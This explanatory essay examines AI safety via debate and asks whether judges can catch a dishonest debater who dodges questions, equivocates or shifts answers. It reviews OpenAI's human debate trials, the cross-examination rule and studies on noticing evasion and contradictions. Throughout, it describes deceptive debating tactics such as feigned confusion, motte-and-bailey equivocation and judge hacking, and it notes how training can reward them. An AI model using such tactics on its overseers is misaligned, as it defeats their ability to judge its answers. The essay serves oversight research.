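# Can a Debate Judge Reliably Spot a Dishonest Debater Who Changes Answers Under Questioning?

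## The debate game and what spotting a dishonest debater means

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot easily check the answers. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the arguments and picks a winner, which earns a reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the scheme at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. In ordinary training from human feedback, people can reward a good answer only if they can recognise one, and some answers have flaws too subtle for them to see. They wanted to get round this limit with a second AI system, which might point out a flaw if it had something to gain from finding it.

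### The 2018 proposal

Both systems see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's equally.

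Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle, rather than listing everything that bears on the choice, which is why the proposal is so strict about changing one's answer. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind debaters at the end of training,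 who already use the best arguments they have.

The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, gives an example of why that might be so. Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle she has drawn covers the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, cannot admit that there is an eye there, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits both the first one and the rest of the picture, while Alice only has to look at the picture. Each player may also reveal one pixel to the judge, so the debate can end with evidence the judge can trust. OpenAI's staff played this game informally and found that the honest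 side tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard.

If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead to honesty. Specifically, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They support it with an analogy to complexity theory and one small experiment, in which two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. When the liar won if the judge made any wrong guess, it could change its lie to fit the pixels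 already revealed, and the honest player's share fell to 74.4%. Holding the liar to one answer made a large difference in this experiment, but the rules enforced it, so the judge never had to notice a change of answer. The players also couldn't dodge questions, because they had no language.

The proposal doesn't require either debater to lie, but most experimenters assign one side a false answer, partly because human debaters may be inclined to tell the truth. Here, a dishonest debater is one that defends a false answer or attacks a correct one, whether it chose that side or an experimenter assigned it.

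### Weak judges and how experimenters score them

A weak judge decides with less knowledge, skill or information than the debaters have. The case that ultimately matters is a person judging systems more capable than any person. Nobody can test that properly, so researchers use substitutes, commonly an information gap between debaters and judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a long science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software certified as verbatim. Because the stories were fiction, the judge could hardly know the answer beforehand and had to work from the transcript, the written record of the debate.

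Debate formats differ in whether the judge can intervene. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. In the basic format of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge reads a finished transcript after a set number of rounds, so only the opponent can press a debater who has avoided a question.

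Irving and colleagues described the information gap as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", but these are different handicaps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact. A judge who has not read the story can still follow every inference about it, while a judge facing a much better reasoner may not be able to follow every inference. Other researchers therefore pair strong debaters with less capable judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, with lay people or lower-ranking models as judges. They ranked the models by benchmark results, which they call a limited measure of the gap.

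Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the verdict matches the known correct answer. Khan and colleagues distinguish it from a debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Computing a win rate doesn't require knowing the correct answer. When the two measures move in opposite directions, the likely cause is judge hacking, winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by being right.

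A judge's accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison. When there are two possible answers, guessing is right about half the time. When a proposer offers one solution and a critic assesses it, the baseline depends on how many solutions are correct. If 70% are correct, a judge who accepts every solution scores 70%. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) replaces plain accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge does on correct and incorrect solutions.

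Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised. A single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opponent. The adviser is assigned the false answer half the time, so consultancy's accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy with truthful advisers and with false ones. A judge who believes every adviser scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training from human ratings, where a system can learn to sound right to people who cannot tell the difference. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warns that consultancy may be too easy to beat, because a real adviser would not be wrong half the time by design. Elasky and colleagues instead let the adviser argue for its own answer, a variant called open consultancy.

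### Three tasks in one short debate

In an invented example, two debaters argue about whether a ferry left on time one evening. Both have the harbour log, but the judge does not. Ana argues, correctly, that the ferry left late, and Ben argues that it left on time. Ana first says that fog caused the delay. Ben replies that the log records a departure at nine, as scheduled. Ana then quotes a line showing that the ferry was still at the quay at twenty past nine. She also corrects her earlier claim, because the log gives a missing crewman as the cause and does not mention fog. When she asks Ben what time the ferry left the quay, he answers that a ferry departs when it closes its doors to passengers, and that the doors closed at nine. He adds that Ana is unreliable because she changed her explanation.

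The judge could be trying to do any of these:

- choose the correct answer, which is that the ferry left late;
- identify the dishonest debater from the way the two of them argued, which means seeing that Ben is the one who misleads;
- point to the statement that was false or changed, which is Ben's claim about "departing", a word that first seemed to mean leaving the quay and then meant shutting the doors.

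A verdict of "late" already implies that Ben defended a false answer, since he and Ana took opposite sides. But a judge can reach that verdict without noticing anything misleading in what Ben said. Someone who has taken this ferry for years and never known it to be on time will say "late", and if asked who was misleading may well name Ana, because she changed her story about the fog. Another judge sees that Ben dodged the question about the quay, but supposes that harbours do keep time by the doors, and so accepts his false answer that the ferry was on time. A third judge thinks Ben is evasive and rules against him, but when asked for the misleading statement picks his jibe about Ana's reliability, which was unkind but had some basis, since she had changed her explanation.

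Irving and colleagues noticed a gap of this kind in the board game Go, where an amateur can easily tell who won but not which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in view. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) now provides some direct evidence from debates. In the study, 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about a detective story. In most of the debates one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, needless jargon or fallacious reasoning, and in half of those debates that side accused the real culprit. Participants answered questions about manipulation only after giving their verdicts. Only 30% correctly named the manipulative side, and 11% the type of manipulation. Those who named the side ruled for it less often (48% did, against 63% of the others), but that alone did not make their verdicts right, because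 the manipulative side could be telling the truth about the culprit. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to stick to the facts of the story, and did not test dodged questions or changed answers, which readers might notice more easily than a padded argument.

### From one verdict to a training reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one AI model plays both debaters. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training then makes better-rewarded outputs more likely. The judge rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct, regardless of her reasoning, so spotting a false statement affects the rewards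 only if it changes votes.

Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the system can state its answer with no opponent and no judge. A user may therefore never see a debate, and any honesty they benefit from has to come from the training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this user, who must decide whether to accept the system's answer, to the judge in a consultancy.

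Someone who wants one question settled cares how often the judge is right, but in training the pattern of the judge's mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose a judge is wrong 40% of the time, at random, regardless of the arguments. A single verdict from this judge would be untrustworthy, but honest debaters would average a reward of 0.6 and dishonest ones 0.4, and training can pick up that difference over many thousands of debates. Now suppose another judge is right 95% of the time on the arguments debaters make at the start of training, but is fooled four times in five by one trick, such as redefining a word under questioning. A debater who finds the trick averages a reward of 0.8 with false answers. Training will reinforce the trick, and soon the judge's accuracy will be well below 95% because the debaters' arguments have changed.

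Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge does more harm by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. OpenAI was already cautious in 2018, when it described debate as a source of training signal, did not guarantee that debaters would arrive at correct statements, and acknowledged that people might be poor judges.

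### The argument for relying on the judge

The case for thinking that a judge will catch a debater like Ben has four premises.

- (A) A judge notices dodges and changed answers on the page.
- (B) Rules can force a hidden change into the open.
- (C) A false answer cannot be defended with consistent answers.
- (D) A changed answer marks the dishonest side.

Therefore verdicts will be right when debaters are questioned.

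The ferry example shows how (A) to (D) are supposed to work together. If (C) is true, Ben cannot answer every question about that evening without contradicting himself, refusing to reply or granting that the ferry was late. He might still hide the problem by staying vague about what he means by "depart". (B) is the hope that some rule can stop him, for instance by making him fix the meaning before he knows what Ana will challenge. Both meanings would then appear in the transcript. If (A) holds, the judge will notice them, and if (D) holds, the judge will correctly conclude who is defending the false answer.

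(D) already looks doubtful, because Ana also changed her explanation, and she did so to correct an honest mistake. (C) is the most demanding of the four, because it rules out both a liar whose story is consistent and a false argument so long that neither debater can find the flaw. If any of the four fails, so does this reason for trusting the verdict. The verdict may still be right, as it was for the judge who knew the ferry from experience.

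## Dodging, shifting meanings and contradictions, and whether readers notice them

Premise (A) is that a judge who reads a debate will notice when a debater dodges a question or changes an answer. Its plausibility depends on what the debater does. A flat refusal to answer is obvious, but a debater can change the meaning of a word halfway through a debate while every sentence in the transcript still looks reasonable.

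### Four kinds of conduct

- Evasion: giving a reply that does not answer the question.
- Equivocation: using one phrase in two senses, and switching to whichever sense is safe when someone challenges it.
- Outright contradiction: making two statements that cannot both be true, even if every word keeps one meaning throughout.
- Honest correction: withdrawing an earlier statement because it now looks wrong, and saying so.

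A single reply can be both an evasion and an equivocation. In the ferry debate, Ana asked when the ferry left the quay, and Ben told her when it closed its doors. He evaded her question, and he also equivocated, because his case had relied on "departed" meaning that the ferry was on its way.

Suppose instead that Ana had asked when the ferry left and Ben had replied, "What do you mean by left?" He hasn't answered, but "left" does have two meanings here, and an honest debater might well ask the same thing. The judge can only tell whether Ben is dodging by how he responds once Ana says she means leaving the quay. An honest debater would then give a time, while an evasive one would find something else wrong with the question.

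"I don't know" is hard to judge too, because it leaves the question unanswered but may be true. Researchers who study political interviews avoid this problem by classifying the reply without judging the motive. In the scheme described in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), claiming ignorance, asking for clarification and declining to answer are all clear non-replies. A judge who took every non-reply as a sign of lying would therefore punish honest debaters for admitting what they don't know.

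Whether a speaker has equivocated or contradicted himself depends on what he meant. Suppose Ben says that the ferry left at 9:00 and later says that it left at 9:25. If by "left" he meant both times that the ferry pulled away from the quay, he has contradicted himself. If he meant the first time that its doors closed, both statements may be true. Using a word in two senses is harmless in itself, and honest people do it constantly. It becomes equivocation when the argument works only if the word has both senses.

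A correction also puts two conflicting statements on the page, so a hurried reader can mistake it for a contradiction. But in a correction, the speaker gives up one of the statements, along with anything that rested on it. Ana could drop the claim about the fog without weakening her case, because her case rested on the log entry about the quay. If Ben said he had misspoken about the departure time but still insisted that the ferry was punctual, he would be using the form of a correction to protect his conclusion.

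### OpenAI's debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried out debate with people as both debaters and judges (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup*). One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, the other defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge tried to pick the correct one. The debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems.

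The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a careful grasp of physics but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried giving the debaters a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but preferred physics because the concepts themselves are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. It looked for questions that the debaters could reliably answer but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong.

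Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the bar this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and because a large effect is quicker to measure than a small one. They had started with a more conventional design, in which debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with how well they did before reading anything, or after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They abandoned this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates still failed to work reliably when very smart and motivated judges could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on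 the task.

Dishonest debaters caused much of the trouble by dodging questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked the other to imagine that the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied, and to say whether the water level would still stay the same after melting. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then added a question of their own. According to Barnes and colleagues, this debater was feigning confusion to stall and to take control of the conversation. A judge would have seen only a sensible-sounding request for clarification.

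In other debates the dishonest side ignored questions, and judges found it hard to keep track of which ones the debaters had dealt with. Both sides tended to repeat slightly different versions of their best argument when they were supposed to be narrowing the disagreement. These problems matter even more under the team's later rules, which required judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so that compelling evidence of a lie should decide the debate. Barnes and colleagues expected this to be easier than weighing two whole arguments against each other, but it is easier only if the judge sees the evidence.

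The write-up gives qualitative findings and no table of judges' accuracy, so readers can't tell how far short of 90% the debates fell or how often a dodge succeeded. Elizabeth Barnes later told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what the team did. People tried to win by any available trick, and the team changed the rules in response. This is a reasonable way to show that a tactic can work on attentive judges, but it poorly measures how often the tactic works.

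### Noticing a dodged question

Psychologists and computational linguists have measured this sort of noticing under more controlled conditions. Their evidence is indirect, because none of it comes from AI debates. (The Brown University study by Liu and colleagues used AI debates but did not cover dodges or changed answers.)

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. In one version the second speaker was asked about universal health care, and in the other about illegal drug use. He gave the same answer, about health care, in both. Viewers then had to pick the question he had been asked from a list of four, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% chose correctly if he had answered the question, and 39% if he had dodged it. The topic of the answer was clear, since 94% of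 48 other people who only read it matched it to the health care question.

How well viewers remembered the question depended heavily on what they were paying attention to. When Rogers and Norton asked viewers to consider how much they liked the speakers, only 25% of those who saw the dodge remembered the real question. When viewers were asked to watch whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered it. A conscientious debate judge is presumably more like the second group, but about three in ten of that group still picked the wrong question.

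The dodge also worked better when it stayed close to the subject. In a second study, 243 listeners heard an audio recording in which the speaker gave the same reply about health care to a question about either drugs or the War on Terror. The drugs question was remembered by 54% of listeners, and the terrorism question by 70%. Listeners also rated the speaker's trustworthiness, likeability, honesty and capability on a six-point scale. Dodging the terrorism question lowered his rating to 2.75, from 3.46 for a proper answer. Dodging the drugs question did not measurably lower it (3.28), and listeners who remembered that question rated him about the same as those who had forgotten it. This is a bad sign for premise (A), because a judge must not only remember the question but also notice that the reply does not fit it and hold that against the debater.

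In a third study, listeners rated a fluent dodge above a halting answer to the right question. The fourth study is more encouraging for debate. When the text of the question stayed on the screen during the reply, the share of viewers who could identify the question after a dodge rose from 39% to 88%. A transcript likewise keeps every question in front of the judge. However, Rogers and Norton tested whether viewers remembered the question, and people who have just had it in view throughout a speech will probably remember it, whether or not they noticed that the speech was about something else. Their viewers also had only two questions to follow, whereas the judges at OpenAI had many and lost track.

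A recent competition tested more directly whether software can tell if a reply answers a question. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), teams built systems to sort US presidents' interview replies into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent replies. The best system scored 0.89 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms and weights each category equally. The median score was 0.72 (*CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026). Systems did much worse at choosing among nine finer labels, such as "deflection" or "partial answer", where the best score was 0.68 and the median about 0.52.

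The five best systems at the three-way task all relied on large language models with elaborate prompts. The winner first assigned one of the nine labels to a reply, then used that label to rate how clear the reply was. If this approach also works for debate judges, a checklist of specific dodges might help them more than a general instruction to watch for evasion, though nobody in the competition tested that.

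The annotators who produced the human labels behind these scores agreed less on telling ambivalent replies from clear ones than on telling clear replies from clear non-replies. Thomas and colleagues trained three annotators and compared their labels on 317 replies, using a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.71 for the first distinction and 0.97 for the second. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives overall figures of 0.64 for the three categories and 0.48 for the nine labels. Software also has trouble with ambivalent replies. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system mostly confused them with clear ones, and the first stage of the CSE-UOI system, which finished third on the three-way task, missed about a quarter of them. A debater who wants to avoid being caught will give a partial or general answer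 rather than refuse to answer, and even trained annotators disagree about such replies.

The competition was easier than judging a debate in two ways. First, a system got credit for matching any one annotator's label, so it could be marked correct even when annotators disagreed. Second, it received each question already paired with its reply, because the organisers had used ChatGPT to split up multi-part questions and had people check the results. In the OpenAI debates, the judges had to separate the questions and match them to replies themselves.

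Detecting every evasion would not be enough for a judge to identify a dishonest debater. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating their labels as a test of whether a politician is truthful. They also cite earlier research on televised interviews, in which politicians gave explicit replies to only 39–46% of questions and other people to 70–89%. The other people therefore left 11–30% of questions without an explicit reply, and it's unlikely that they were lying each time.

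### Noticing a contradiction

A contradiction might be easier to catch than a dodge, because both conflicting statements are on the page. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 psychology students that the texts they were given could contain contradictions, and asked them to find any that did. An experimenter first explained the contradictions in a practice text. The students read at their own pace, and the contradictory sentences were always next to each other at the end of a text. In a text about political media, for example, one sentence reported "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference" and the next set out to explain "this stability" in voters' opinions.

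The students still missed many contradictions. When the text was a single paragraph and the second sentence referred to the contradictory claim as something already established ("this stability"), they missed 11%. When the sentence presented the claim as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions"), they missed 32%. When two paragraphs without contradictions came first, the figures rose to 36% and 62%. These percentages count every miss, whereas the 51% that Glenberg and colleagues emphasise leaves out students who said they had understood the text poorly. Their explanation is that readers check a sentence against what came before when its wording refers back, and otherwise just add it to what they know. A debater could exploit this by presenting a changed answer as part of a new argument.

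Few contradictory statements in a debate will be as close together as these. In two earlier, unpublished studies, Glenberg and colleagues gave readers a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted something they could infer from the earlier parts. They did not tell readers to look for contradictions, and 92% of readers in one study and 95% in the other said they were confident they had understood the late passage. They also interviewed the readers in the second study and found none who had noticed the contradiction without mentioning it.

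*Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992) reports an experiment in which many people failed to notice conflicting statements in a short paragraph. When asked later what they had read, these people often remembered only one of the two statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. The paper attributes this to excessive faith in their overall interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs. A judge who already leans towards Ben may also explain away a contradiction, by giving his second answer a harmless reading that Ben never offered.

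*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) compares how well people and language models notice contradictions in short stories. The researchers altered the later parts of half the stories to conflict with a fact from the beginning. Nine undergraduates studying English judged 50 of the stories and were right 76% of the time about whether a story contained such an error, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 0.68 on a measure of whether they could also point to the conflicting sentences, where declaring every story free of errors would score 0.50. The stories averaged only 731 words.

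The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also scored 76% but made different mistakes. The students mostly overlooked details, while models often flagged contradictions that were not there, for instance when a character was bluffing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a character who tried on several suits after saying that he would not try any suit more than once. In a debate, a false alarm like that could make an honest debater lose. People raise false alarms too. Glenberg and colleagues' students reported contradictions in 17% of the one-paragraph texts that had none, and in 30% of the three-paragraph ones.

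The models did much worse on longer stories. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the highest accuracy was 61%, from OpenAI's o1, and most models were close to guessing. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do much better. There is some newer evidence that the weakness persists, at least in models that anyone can download and run. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen such models on chains of premises. Models that could follow a long chain and ignore many distractions still failed when the premises conflicted. Five models trained mainly to follow instructions scored zero at detecting the conflict, apparently because they kept reasoning to a conclusion as usual. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning did better, but none reached 95%. A weak AI judge could fail in the same way, following each of a debater's steps without noticing that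 two of them contradict each other.

Trained people also miss subtle contradictions in long documents. *LegalWiz* (2025), a paper on legal texts, cites an earlier test, ContraDoc, in which annotators missed many of them and OpenAI's GPT-4 also did poorly.

### The iceberg's displacement

None of these experiments covers equivocation, which remained a problem for the OpenAI team even after it found a way to limit dodging. The team had each round deal with one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim. Dishonest debaters still avoided committing to one position by making claims vague enough to defend in more than one way.

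Barnes and colleagues give an example from a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The argument has this form:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over". A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and letting out some air barely changes the iceberg's weight. So the total volume below the waterline stays the same and nothing spills. But the ice sits lower, because it now fills space below the waterline that the air used to fill. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean the total volume below the waterline or just the volume of ice there.

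| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of ice below the waterline | Yes | No |
| Volume of ice and air below the waterline | No | Yes |

The argument needs a single meaning with a "yes" in both columns, and neither meaning has that. Yet the dishonest debater has a good reply to each possible attack. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest one says it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water would spill, the dishonest one talks about the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that sounds similar.

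Either reply is relevant and true under the meaning it uses, so a judge looking for evasions will find none. The judge may not see a contradiction either, because the debate follows only one line of attack and the dishonest debater may have to state only one of the two meanings. To catch the switch, the judge has to remember how the original argument used the phrase and work out that the argument fails with the new meaning. That requires some understanding of physics, which the judge was chosen for not having.

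The honest debater can try to explain that its opponent first used the claim to show that the total amount of displaced water increases, and is now defending only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations sometimes worked, but not reliably. The explanations are hard to follow, and the rules allowed each side only 250 characters per round for objections.

Asking "Which do you mean?" was not enough in these debates, because there were more than two possible meanings and little room to sort them out. "Displacement" could also refer to the air that the iceberg pushes aside, or to an effect of its weight, and "weight" itself had two meanings that gave slightly different results. Settling one ambiguity left others for the dishonest debater to use. The judge also couldn't simply rule against whoever was ambiguous, since an honest debater who has to explain unfamiliar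 physics in 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

The dishonest debater gains an advantage by choosing a meaning after seeing the attack. The team therefore looked for a way to question an earlier copy of the debater, one that did not yet know which half of its argument it would have to defend.

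## Cross-examining an earlier copy of the debater

Premise (B) is that rules can expose a hidden change of answer. Barnes and colleagues proposed one such rule, which they called cross-examination. A debater who wants to know what an opponent meant by a statement asks a copy of that opponent, restored to its state just after it wrote the statement. The copy has seen nothing that came later, so it cannot tailor its answer to the other debater's attack.

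Elizabeth Barnes told Filan that she had first looked for a way to make debaters commit in advance to every claim they might need. She considered having them list these claims and then argue only by pointing to items on the list, but no list could cover everything a hostile opponent might ask. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater, which lacks the knowledge it gained later. Debaters then don't have to write out their commitments, because the questioner can ask for any of them when it matters.

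### The rule

In any round of the team's debates, a debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. It works like this:

1. The debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or a reply to a previous question.
2. The experimenters make a copy of the opponent as it was directly after writing that text.
3. The debater asks the copy a question of at most 200 characters.
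4. The copy replies in at most 200 characters.
5. The debater quotes the question and the reply in the transcript, which also names the side that answered.

The debater may ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which reply to show. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until someone quotes it. Debaters can also use it early to find out which claims both sides accept, or to make an opponent take a position on something it would rather leave open.

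Copying a language model is easy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can query the same model again with debate messages removed from its context, the text it reads before replying. Their formal definition also lets the judge question copies and forbids the copies to communicate with each other.

Questioning an earlier copy helps because equivocation works only if the debater can choose a meaning after seeing the attack, which the copy hasn't seen. To address equivocation, Barnes defined a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. A copy may guess from the question that its wording is under suspicion, but it doesn't know which part of its argument it will have to defend.

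However, the copy lacks only the later moves, and still has all the debater's knowledge of the subject. In the ferry debate, Ana could question a copy of Ben from just after he said that the log recorded a departure at nine, before she quoted the line about twenty past. But Ben had read the log too, so a careful copy would see the danger and reply that "departure" meant closing the doors. Ana would still gain something, because the judge would have this definition in writing and Ben could not go back to the other one. She would then have to convince the judge that closing the doors is not leaving, and a judge who thinks harbours time departures by when the doors close would still side with Ben.

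### The primes between 5 and 10

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims there are five, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support this count, the dishonest debater says that two of the five lie "between 5 and 10", which leaves three up to 5.

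The phrase doesn't specify whether the range includes 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice and the total is wrong. If it doesn't, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime in the range. The dishonest debater therefore has to include 5 when defending the count and exclude it when defending the addition.

Before objecting, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The reply is "greater than 5 and at most 10". So the honest debater objects that only one prime fits, and shows the judge the question and the reply. The judge now has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10. If the reply had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count of two and attacked the addition instead.

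In this example, the honest debater asked before attacking, so a live opponent would have known no more than a copy about which answer was convenient. The copy is needed when the ambiguity is discovered only after the attack. If the honest debater had already disputed the count, a live opponent could have said that 5 was in the range all along. A copy from before the objection wouldn't know that this was the convenient answer.

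The example is also easy because the phrase has only two plausible meanings, mathematical symbols can distinguish them exactly, and anyone who knows what a prime is can check the result. But in the iceberg debate, "displacement" had more than two meanings, and the judge didn't understand the physics.

### Committing, contradicting or refusing

According to Barnes and colleagues, if a dishonest debater's copies all give the same meaning under cross-examination, the honest debater can attack whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If the copies give different meanings, the honest debater can show the judge the inconsistency. Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater, because the honest debater can repeat the question. If each copy picks one of two meanings with equal probability, the chance that ten replies all agree is 2 × 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.2%, so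 both meanings will almost certainly appear.

A debater that commits to an answer may never contradict itself, as in the prime-number debate, where it lost because its claim was false. Cross-examination then helps the judge choose the right answer, even though there is no change of answer to detect. It still relies on the honest debater to find the flaw and on the judge to recognise it.

The honest debater also has to know which question to ask. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that each debater knows everything the other knows. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would be copies of one model and would share activations, the internal signals that a network computes as it reads. Each would then know how the other was going to answer. Without shared activations, two copies could easily know different things, since each has reason to spend its effort on its own case. The honest debater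 would then have to ask to find out how its opponent will answer, and it might not think to ask about a phrase that looks clear.

The copy might also refuse to answer, or say that none of the options is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the complaint, and if that fails, quote the replies to show that its opponent is being evasive. They add that a debater that won't say whether a claim is true, on the grounds that the claim "is framed in the wrong way", shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. It has to say something specific to win, and the honest debater can attack those specific statements.

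But honest debaters will sometimes have to reject a question too. If "displacement" has four possible meanings and the question lists only two, the true answer may be "neither". The judge must then decide whether the objection is reasonable, so premise (B) depends on premise (A).

The team acknowledged the weakness, writing, "It seems possible that there's a dishonest strategy that breaks it". They expected such a strategy to mix evasion with inconsistency. For example, some copies might object to the wording of the question, while others give a definition loose enough to fit either meaning. These replies would not contradict each other or commit the debater to anything. A commenter on the write-up added that a debater cornered on one point will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

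### Ten questions and one quoted reply

A debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge. This rule is meant to catch liars who answer at random, but dishonest debaters can also use it against honest opponents whose wording is not perfectly consistent. Suppose an honest debater gives a stray reply 10% of the time, perhaps writing "less than 10" when it means "at most 10". If the replies are independent, the chance that all ten are fine is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the dishonest debater has about a 65% chance of getting at least one stray reply.

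| Share of replies that stray | Chance of at least one stray reply in ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |

These figures are for a single question. If 10% of an honest debater's replies stray, a dishonest debater that asks three different questions ten times each has a 96% chance of finding at least one stray reply. To keep the risk at 5% for one question asked ten times, an honest debater has to answer consistently about 199 times in 200. The 10% is an illustration, and the real rate for a well-trained debater depends on the model and the question. Questions about a badly defined concept would presumably produce more stray replies than questions about the endpoints of a range.

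One stray reply could lose a debater the debate, because under the team's rules compelling evidence of a lie should decide the outcome. The judge would see two statements from the same debater that don't match and wouldn't know that the other nine replies were fine.

The simplest fix is to show the judge all ten replies. Suppose the judge accepts a meaning as the debater's own if at least eight of them give it. An honest debater that gives a different meaning 10% of the time passes this test about 93% of the time, whereas a liar that switches evenly between two meanings passes about 11% of the time. The liar can pass more often by favouring one meaning, but if it gives that meaning nine times out of ten, it has more or less committed to it, and the honest debater can attack it on that basis.

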